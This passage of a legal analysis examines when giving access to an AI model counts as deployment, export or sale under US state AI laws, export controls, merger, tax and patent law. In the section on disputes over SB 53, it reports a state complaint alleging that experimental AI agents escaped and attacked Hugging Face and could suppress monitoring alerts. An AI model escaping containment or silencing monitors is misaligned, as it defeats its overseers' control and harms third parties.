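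"Developing" could also cover more than the drafters probably intended. If the rival at step (g) takes its licence mainly to train Model M further, the original developer can argue that it provided the weights for the purpose of developing the model. If that argument succeeded, giving a competitor a complete copy would not count as deployment, while offering an API to one paying customer would. A court might avoid this result by limiting the exception to development on the original developer's behalf, but it would have to read that limit into the text.

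### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it closely follows SB 53 in many respects, with a few important differences.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, license, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The cloud company at step (e) therefore has none of a frontier developer's duties for Model M, and neither does the bank at step (f) if it only runs its copy. The original developer keeps those duties.

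Law firms summarise the act's scope differently. Davis Wright Tremaine says that it applies to developers who make their models available in New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, quotes a wider phrase, models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. A company that trains a model in New York but offers it to nobody fits only the second description. Even a company within the act's scope does not owe a transparency report until that duty's own trigger is met.

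Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also follows California's approach. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says a developer must publish its transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

Illinois adds two duties for large developers, neither of which depends on release. The first is an independent audit, which Skadden say is unique to Illinois among the three states. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The second is to file a disclosure statement. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says that a large developer generally may not "develop,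 deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. Penalties for disclosure failures run up to $1,000 a day. If Model M's developer trained it in Illinois, the disclosure duty would apply at step (a).

| Law | API access | Limited preview | Developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes, unless mainly for developing or evaluating the model | No transparency report, but large developers send the state summaries of risk from internal use |
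| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Very likely, since it tracks California's law | Probably as in California | Probably no transparency report, though the act's scope includes models developed or operating in the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Very likely, since it follows California's law | Probably as in California | Probably no transparency report, but a large developer needs a disclosure statement to develop or operate a model in the state |

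### The federal version of the definition

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill described above, uses the same four activities as SB 53 and a nearly identical exception for developing or evaluating a model, but it requires that the developer make the model available "in commerce". A developer that gives a university a free copy for cancer research deploys the model under SB 53, but could argue under the federal bill that the gift is not commerce.

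SB 53 also lacks the federal bill's delay for models deployed under confidentiality obligations. It lets a developer black out parts of a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the developer must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. So if a preview counts as deployment, a developer in California can't keep the model's existence secret while twelve companies use it.

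### Disputes over SB 53

An early dispute concerned a public launch, so the meaning of "deploy" was not in doubt. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

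California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns conduct before release. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that in July, agents running on experimental versions escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

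The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes an unfair competition claim concerning misleading statements about safety and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and a public nuisance claim concerning the danger that unsafe testing poses to the public. Neither claim requires the state to prove that OpenAI deployed a model. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so the state might try to support its claim with a breach of SB 53, but the claim as IBTimes UK describes it does not depend on one.

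The attack would be hard to fit into SB 53's definition in any case, because although the agents acted on Hugging Face's computers, OpenAI had not made the model available for Hugging Face to use. Some of SB 53's duties apply without a deployment, including a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk and a requirement to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But most kinds of reportable incident involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, which a hack of a software platform would seldom cause. A case about testing would be easier to bring under the more general statutes.

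The Associated Press account of the complaint mentions "internally deployed" agents that could suppress monitoring alerts. The phrase is commonly used for a model used inside its developer's company, but deployment under SB 53 always involves a third party.

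## Export control: from handing over a copy to giving access

The European and Californian tests both treat API access as a release, but for years American export control did not. A company exported software only if the software itself, or the knowledge behind it, reached a foreigner. The Commerce Department applied this test to cloud services from 2009. In June 2026, however, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two hosted models, even though the company was not giving anyone the weights.

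### The case for a transfer test

The argument for counting only transfers is that access the owner can end at any time is not yet a loss. A customer at step (d) of Model M never holds the weights, so if the developer closes the account, the customer keeps only its old answers. The bank at step (f) could keep running its copy after the contract ends, in breach of its licence, and the developer might never find out. On this view, the law should step in before a copy leaves the developer, because no one can prevent the loss after that.

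A transfer test is also easy to apply, because a developer knows whether it has sent out a copy of its weights. It does not have to decide whether a preview customer is mainly evaluating the model, as California's exception requires, or find out the nationality of every chat user. The test also fits ordinary ideas about services, since a passenger on an American airline uses the aircraft without acquiring it.

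The argument's weakness is that some dangers come from a model's answers. A foreign intelligence service can use those answers to help with a cyberattack without having the weights, and the developer can cut off its access only after noticing what it is doing. A transfer test therefore deals well with the loss of a model but badly with its misuse.

### "Export" and "release" in the regulations

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", including dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The statute defines "technology" as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*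 (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) gives "export" two main meanings. The first is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. Emailing Model M's weights to a bank in Singapore would be an export in this sense, and the developer would need a licence if the weights were a controlled item.

The second meaning is "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is a "deemed export", which the regulations treat as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Citizens and lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons. If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa reads controlled technology at her desk in San Francisco, her employer has exported it to Brazil. The rule covers the source code that programmers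 write but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

Neither meaning depends on who owns the item. A sale, licence or loan is an export if the item leaves the country, but not if nothing leaves and no foreigner learns anything. Some spacecraft are an exception, because transferring their registration, control or ownership to a foreign person is an export even if the spacecraft stays where it is. The drafters did not make a transfer of control a trigger for software.

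Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item "reveals" technology or source code, or when someone passes the information on in speech or writing. The test depends on what the foreign person learns. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites BIS's 2016 explanation of the rule, which says that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology that nobody has yet seen.

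The section also requires authorisation for any act that causes a release through "access information", which might include a customer's API key. But the clause applies only if the key leads to a release, so it doesn't help to decide whether using a model counts as a release.

### Three opinions on cloud computing

Businesses that rent out computing power needed to know whether letting a foreign customer log in counted as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2009) issued an opinion in response to a request it received in October 2008 about customers who stored data on a provider's computers or ran programs there on their own data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) reported that BIS concluded that providing computing capacity is a service and not by itself an export. According to Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014), this is because the provider does not ship or transmit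 any goods, software or technology to the customer. The lawyer DeButts (2014) adds that this holds only if the provider does not export controlled software or technology while providing the service. A provider that sent a foreign customer a controlled program to install would still need a licence.

Under the opinion, the customer was responsible for any controlled data it moved across a border. Nixon Peabody pointed out that this put the burden of compliance on users, and Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) described the logic as a little odd.

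A second opinion, from January 2011, covered cloud computing and the deemed-export rule, which applies to foreigners inside the United States. Export Law Blog criticised this opinion too. But Mayer Brown finds a consistent position across all the opinions, that remote access to cloud-based software is neither an export nor a deemed export if no technology or source code is transferred.

The third opinion (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) deals with the case closest to an AI model behind an API. The requester asked whether the 2009 opinion applied to "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use all of a program's features without downloading it. BIS reaffirmed its position, although Morgan Lewis warned that some common practices of cloud providers could still bring a service under the regulations. In DeButts's view, this opinion completed the guidance on how a company could serve customers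 abroad without export authorisation.

The 2014 question describes step (d) of Model M almost exactly if "program" is replaced with "model". The comparison is limited, though, because the requests concerned storage, computing capacity and ordinary applications, not software whose output might itself be sensitive. A hosted spreadsheet works on what the customer enters, whereas a model can supply knowledge the customer never had. Industry nevertheless relied on the opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

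### The 2025 control on model weights

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It capped exports of advanced chips country by country and added model weights to the list of controlled items. According to Mayer Brown, the rule applied to weights, not models, and did not settle whether a model is "technology".

This made it a rule about transferring weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that a control on weights doesn't affect ordinary API users, who never receive them. It does affect the developer's foreign employees if they handle the weights. On the natural reading, the rule could have required a licence to give a foreign bank its copy of Model M at step (f), but not to give foreign customers API access at step (d).

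Representative Amo of Rhode Island told the House that Biden had used the rule to try to stop adversaries from using American chips remotely, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the whole rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The Harvard Law Review essay treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. A year later, the Commerce Department in practice had no working control on weights, and it had never had one on the use of a hosted model.

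### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Going by the dates in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

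On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to a foreign person. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the effect as a suspension of all access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

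The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This letter, by contrast, applied to every foreign person in the world.

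The letter cited two legal provisions but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company later wrote that the method came from a report by Amazon researchers and that much weaker models could produce the same results. The government thought the problem was more serious. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026).

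Anthropic cut off all its customers from both models because the order applied to people based on their nationality, which the company could not reliably check in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order covered a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago but not an American in Paris. According to an overview on Mondaq (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply and later changed its privacy policy so it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. Anthropic switched both models off within hours, which it could not have done with weights that people had already downloaded. Its other models stayed available.

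Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored the model to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. On the same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

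On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of either model, including for deemed exports. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

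The controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The model had been on sale for three days before the order.

### Whether the order stretched the law

One of the two provisions in the letter, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Both provisions cover exports and other transfers of an item, so the government still has to show that giving someone access to a hosted model counts as such a transfer.

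The Harvard Law Review essay argues that giving access to a model is not a release, at least for users inside the United States. These users send a prompt and get a reply without seeing the weights, architecture or source code, so the exchange reveals no technology. The essay also addresses a likely government objection based on distillation, that a foreign laboratory could ask a model many questions and train its own model on the replies. It responds that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a programmer can, with effort, work out the source code from it. The essay concludes that the possibility of extraction alone cannot turn access into a release.

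This is a good argument against banning all foreign users, since few of them are distilling anything. It is less convincing against banning a customer whom the developer has caught distilling, because the extraction is then more than a possibility.

The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations, because Anthropic had described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the essay's main argument is that users of an API never receive the software, and if so, it is hard to see how Anthropic could have disseminated it by letting them use it.

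Mayer Brown objects to an earlier step in the government's reasoning, the classification of the models as "technology". To qualify, the models must be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not name one. The word "models" in the regulations' definition dates back to at least 1996 and has nothing to do with AI. The firm also calls it unprecedented to base a licence requirement covering every foreign person on provisions about military intelligence in particular countries. It does accept that the models' reported cyber capabilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

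Four members of Congress from both parties, including Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, questioned the procedure in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process that licences do. That explanation may be enough for section 744.22(b), but it doesn't obviously answer the members' question about emerging technologies, which concerns a different provision.

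Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the broader complaint that the government wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone, including Americans, and chose export control because it knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. If so, the government used a law about foreigners to create a general licensing power over AI models that no statute authorized.

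### The argument that existing law is enough

Three days after the order arrived, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gave it a more favourable reading. He called its legal framework "facially plausible" and distinguished three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its outputs and remote use of it. Weights fit the regulations best, but a control on them would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff. Outputs fit less well, though an answer is arguably "technology" if it contains information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Remote use fits worst, and he thought it far from clear that it is an export at all.

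This theory avoids the dispute about release, because the user does receive the answer. An answer sent to a user in Toronto is also literally a transmission out of the United States. But most answers, such as a summary of a lease, contain no technology for cyberattacks. The theory therefore supports a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's safeguards can't reliably separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the safeguards can do this, which is a question of fact.

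The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name and did not mention outputs or say which controlled items they might help to produce. It adds that outputs not yet generated are only "potential access", which BIS itself has said is not a release. The first objection concerns how Lutnick drafted this letter, and a later letter could meet it by naming the outputs and the items, but the second would be harder to overcome by redrafting.

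The Commerce Department has not published a legal defence of its reading of "release". Kessler's July testimony covered the models' risks and the procedure for the letter. On the arguments so far, the department's authority looks fairly strong over foreign employees who handle weights, arguable over specific dangerous answers, and weak over ordinary API use by foreigners. The order's ban on that API use also made Anthropic shut the models down for everyone.

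### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on this gap before the order. The *Remote Access Security Act*, which Representative Lawler of New York introduced in April 2025, would let the Commerce Department regulate "remote access" to controlled items. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. In early August, the bill and a companion bill from Senator McCormick of Pennsylvania were still with the Senate Banking Committee.

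The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under American export jurisdiction, over a network connection from a different location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It does not require a copy to move or the user to learn how the item works. If Model M were under that jurisdiction and the Secretary had made that determination, the department could require a licence for foreign customers at step (d), and even for foreign customers of the preview at step (c). The definition would also cover a foreign national in California who used a server in Virginia.

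The House debate was mostly about Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. Representative Huizenga of Michigan said "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Representative Baumgartner of Washington told the House that the definition was limited to foreign persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The text the House passed has no such list and refers only to "a foreign person", so it would allow a licence requirement as broad as the one for Fable 5.

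Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that the Commerce Department lacks this power. Lawler told the House that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items", and Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needs more authority. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because a court would interpret the 2018 act mainly from its own words, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law. In the same debate, Amo said more cautiously that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access.

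The bill would add remote access to the statute as a separate category alongside exports, re-exports and transfers, without changing the meaning of "export". A drafter can therefore extend an export rule to APIs without calling every login an export. The bill would not control any model by itself. The department would still have to write regulations and keep the relevant committees of Congress informed as it did so.

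### No ruling from the courts

A lawsuit could have settled what "release" means. Legion LegalTech, a company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion's commercial licence let it use the model but gave it no copy. Under the order, Anthropic also needed an export licence, which is government permission, before it could let Legion's Canadian staff use the model. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Legion dropped the case once access returned. The court therefore never decided whether API access is an export.

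Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could replace private letters with a public rule that uses a temporary category in its control list to set technical thresholds for the models that concern it. The developer of Model M would then at least know in advance whether it needed a licence. Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to develop more rules on releases of frontier models. For now, he pointed to the voluntary review under the June executive order. According to S&P Global, he added that BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer did not take part in that review.

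## When merger, tax, patent and copyright law treat a licence as a sale

No court has decided whether API access exports a model, but courts and agencies in other fields have often decided whether a licence transfers so much that the law should treat it as a sale. They give little weight to whether the contract says "licence" or "sale", because the parties choose the word and may pick one that avoids a filing or a tax. The test they use depends on the purpose of the law. A merger regulator needs to know who can still compete after a deal, while a copyright court may have to decide whether a customer can resell a copy it paid for.

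### Exclusive drug licences in American merger law

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the US government of large acquisitions and wait before completing them, so that the government can first go to court if a deal would harm competition. The act covers acquisitions of assets, including patents, so a drug company that buys a valuable patent may have to file. But the company could get nearly the same result by leaving the patent in the inventor's name and taking a licence that bars everyone else, including the inventor, from using it.

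The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act together with the Justice Department. FTC staff long treated such a licence as an acquisition if it gave the licensee the exclusive right to "make, use, and sell" the product. Drug companies then began to sign licences that let the owner keep the right to manufacture, but only for the licensee. These deals did not meet the staff's test, even though only the licensee could sell the drug on its own account.

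The current rule, 16 CFR 801.2(g), applies if a licence transfers "all commercially significant rights" to a pharmaceutical patent, so that only the licensee can use the patent commercially. The FTC argued in the Federal Register's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2013) that an exclusive licence is in substance the same as a purchase and can harm competition in the same way. A licence can be a reportable acquisition even if the owner still manufactures for the licensee, helps to market the drug and shares the profits, or if the licence covers only part of the patent, such as its use against Alzheimer's disease.

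Merger law does not treat an exclusive distribution agreement as a sale, because the distributor may only sell the product and the owner keeps the other rights to the patent. Nor does it treat a "co-exclusive" licence, under which more than one company may use the patent, as a sale. In a letter to the FTC, a party to one licence argued that it did not have to file a merger notification because the owner was keeping several patent rights that the owner had not licensed exclusively.

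The industry's trade association, PhRMA, sued over the rule and lost in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Pharmaceutical Research v. FTC*, Judge Edwards (2015) wrote that PhRMA had not disputed that these licences were acquisitions. It objected only that the rule singled out one industry. The FTC had a good answer, since all 66 filings it had received for exclusive patent licences in five years concerned drugs.

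The case therefore supports regulating one industry at a time more than it supports the test itself, which nobody challenged. The court also relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024, so an agency that wrote a similar rule for AI models could not count on the same deference.

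The FTC said that exclusive patent licences in other industries "remain potentially reportable". If Model M's developer gave one company the sole right to use the model commercially, the parties would have good reason to ask the FTC whether they had to report the deal. The paying customers at step (d) would have no such reason, because none of them has an exclusive right.

### Microsoft's licence from Inflection

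Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has reviewed a deal in which the licence was not exclusive. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft hired almost the entire staff of Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, in March 2024, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a licence to Inflection's intellectual property and for a promise that Inflection would not sue over the hiring. Inflection kept Pi and its intellectual property, which it could still license to others.

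Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA can review a deal if two "enterprises" cease to be distinct and the deal is large enough by turnover or share of supply. An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", whatever legal entity carries them on. The UK Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", such as machines or workers that a company could have obtained separately on the open market. An acquirer has taken over an enterprise if it gets more than bare assets because the assets already worked together, and if the old activity in some sense continues.

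Microsoft argued that it had obtained only bare assets, because the employees had resigned one by one, the deal did not depend on how many accepted its job offers, and some had gone elsewhere. It said it needed the licence only so that its recruits could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. The recruits now worked on Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot.

The CMA replied that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people who understand it keep developing it. The team was therefore the core of the business, and hiring it was enough to make the deal a merger even without the licence. The licence strengthened this conclusion, because Microsoft then had nearly all the staff, the know-how and the intellectual property. Microsoft had even agreed to lend some of the recruits back to help Inflection's new employees. This reasoning seems right for a company whose product would be out of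 date within a year, but it would be less convincing if the company's main asset were a patent with 15 years to run.

The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had few users and rivals could easily copy its features. A finding that a deal is reviewable is therefore weak evidence that the regulator will stop it.

The CMA decided that two of Microsoft's other partnerships did not qualify for merger review. The first decision, in *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024), concerned the French developer Mistral. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA accepted that Microsoft lacked "material influence" over Mistral, which is the lowest level of control that can create a merger under British law. The second, in *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, came in March 2025. According to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*,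 Microsoft held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, and OpenAI could also commercialise that property.

Microsoft's licence from OpenAI was thus more exclusive than its licence from Inflection, but only the Inflection deal was a merger, because Inflection's team moved to Microsoft, whereas OpenAI's team stayed and Microsoft did not gain control of OpenAI. This comparison is relevant to step (g) of Model M, where a rival takes a licence to the weights and hires the team. In Britain, hiring the team could make that deal reviewable even if the rival never received the weights.

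### Nvidia's licence from Groq

American agencies are now investigating a similar but much larger deal. In December 2025, Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running AI models, announced a "non-exclusive licensing agreement" with Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia, while Groq would remain independent and continue its cloud service.

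Nvidia paid $13.0 billion when its licensing deal with Groq closed and owed another $4.0 billion within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). It recorded $2.5 billion of technology and $14.4 billion of goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* quotes Nvidia's annual report as attributing the goodwill primarily to "the workforce and future development of the licensed technology". About 85% of the recorded value was therefore goodwill rather than existing technology.

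Under American accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as the acquisition of a business, while Groq described it as a licence. The accounting definition doesn't decide what counts as an acquisition under merger law, but it weakens the argument that Nvidia only licensed technology. But Nvidia also reported that it bought no customer contracts, existing products or shares. Groq still runs data centres and has raised new money, although the Financial Times reported that it had given up designing chips.

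The deal seems to fall outside the test for drug patents, because a non-exclusive licence does not transfer all commercially significant rights, and hiring people is not normally an acquisition of assets. But another premerger rule, 16 CFR 801.90, requires the agencies to disregard any device that companies use to avoid filing and to apply the act to the substance of the transaction. The government would have to show that avoiding filing was a purpose of the deal's structure, which is harder than pointing to an exclusivity clause.

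In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the department was examining whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* cites two unnamed people familiar with the inquiry. One said the department opened the inquiry shortly after the deal was announced and had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information. Both said the department might find no wrongdoing, or might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal. Nvidia defended the deal as an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs.

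In January 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg that the agency had also begun to examine whether companies structure such deals to escape scrutiny. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal called the deals "de facto mergers" in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department. In late October, NDTV carried a Reuters report that the Justice Department was asking about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and, more broadly, about its acquisitions, investments and sales practices (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). The department had also looked at Nvidia's conduct after the Groq licence, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*.

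Neither agency has announced a case against a deal of this kind or a rule like the one for drug licences. A ruling may come sooner from a private lawsuit in Delaware, where two former Groq engineers are suing the old board. They allege that the deal kept billions of dollars from other shareholders, but concede that no Delaware court has directly answered the question. Groq calls the suit meritless. The suit concerns what a board owes its shareholders, so even a win for the engineers would not settle when companies must notify the government.

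### Tax: a copy, a right to copy, or a service

Countries tax sales, rents, royalties and service fees differently, so a tax authority has to decide what a customer is really paying for. In the United States, Treasury regulation 1.861-18 has done this for computer programs in international transactions since 1998. It sorts them into four categories:

- transfers of copyright rights, such as the right to make copies and distribute them to the public
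- transfers of a copy of the program
- services to develop or modify a program
- know-how, meaning secret information about programming techniques that the parties have specifically contracted for.

Under the regulation, a transfer of copyright rights is a sale if the owner gives up all substantial rights, and otherwise a licence that produces royalties. A transfer of a copy is a sale if the customer takes on the benefits and burdens of owning that copy, and otherwise a lease that produces rent. Someone who pays once for a boxed program and may use it forever has bought a copy, even if the paper in the box calls the deal a licence. If the customer may use the program for only a week, the transfer is a lease. The same rules apply whether the program arrives on a disk or by download, because the economic substance is the same.

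Regulation 1.861-19, which the Treasury issued in January 2025, classifies all cloud transactions as services. In a cloud transaction, a customer gets on-demand access to hardware or digital content over a network. The Treasury had proposed weighing several factors to decide whether a cloud transaction was a service or a lease, but dropped that test from the final rule. API access to Model M fits the definition of a cloud transaction well.

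The tax on a payment can depend heavily on its category. Suppose Model M's developer is a foreign company with all its staff and computers abroad, in a country that has no tax treaty with the United States, and an American bank pays it $10 million. The United States taxes such a company at 30% on rents and royalties from property used in the United States. If the payment falls into that category, the bank has to withhold $3 million.

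| What the bank gets for $10 million | Category | US tax withheld |
|---|---|---|
| API access for three years | Service performed abroad | $0 |
| A copy to run for three years and then delete | Lease of a copy used in the US | $3 million |
| A copy to keep and use forever | Sale of a copy made abroad | $0 |
| The right to copy the model and distribute it to other American businesses for three years | Licence of a copyright right used in the US | $3 million |

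The bank might send the model the same questions and get the same answers under the first three contracts. The tax differs because the law taxes the use of the developer's property in the United States, but not the work the developer does abroad or, in this example, its sale of a finished product.

Regulation 1.861-18 may not apply to a model's weights. It covers content that copyright protects, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers produced by training. The regulation's definition of a computer program includes data incidental to running the program, and the weights would most easily qualify as such data. But a model fits this definition poorly, because the software that runs the weights is often short and freely available, and nearly all of the value is in the data that would be classed as incidental.

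### Patents: licensing a process or supplying a program

Under American law, an inventor who puts an invention on sale has one year to apply for a patent. Without this limit, an inventor could profit from it for a decade, apply only when competitors appeared, and still get a full patent term. The courts have therefore had to decide whether a licence puts an invention "on sale".

John Kollar invented a chemical process and assigned his rights to Redox Technologies. More than a year before he applied for a patent, Redox agreed to give the chemical company Celanese technical information and the right to use the process commercially. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held in *In re Kollar* (2002) that this was not a sale of the process. A process is a series of steps, and Celanese had received a description of them and permission to carry them out. It still had to develop the process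 before it could make anything to sell.

The same court reached the opposite result in *Minton v. NASD* (2003). Vernon Minton had leased a securities-trading program to a brokerage more than a year before he applied for a patent on the trading method. When he sued the National Association of Securities Dealers for infringement, the court treated the lease as a sale and held his patent invalid. Minton had kept ownership of the program, as Kollar's side had kept the rights to the process, but the brokerage had received a fully working program that carried out the method, so it could use the invention at once.

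The outcome in both cases depended on whether the customer got something that worked. If a developer licensed a paper describing a new way to train models, the licence would resemble Kollar's, while the bank's working copy of Model M at step (f) resembles Minton's program. But the customer doesn't always need a copy, because the court said in *Kollar* that carrying out a process for payment would also put the process on sale. Paid API access at step (d) would therefore probably start the time limit for patenting a method that the developer uses to answer customers' requests. The free preview at step (c) is less clear, since a sale normally involves payment, although a separate bar on public use might apply.

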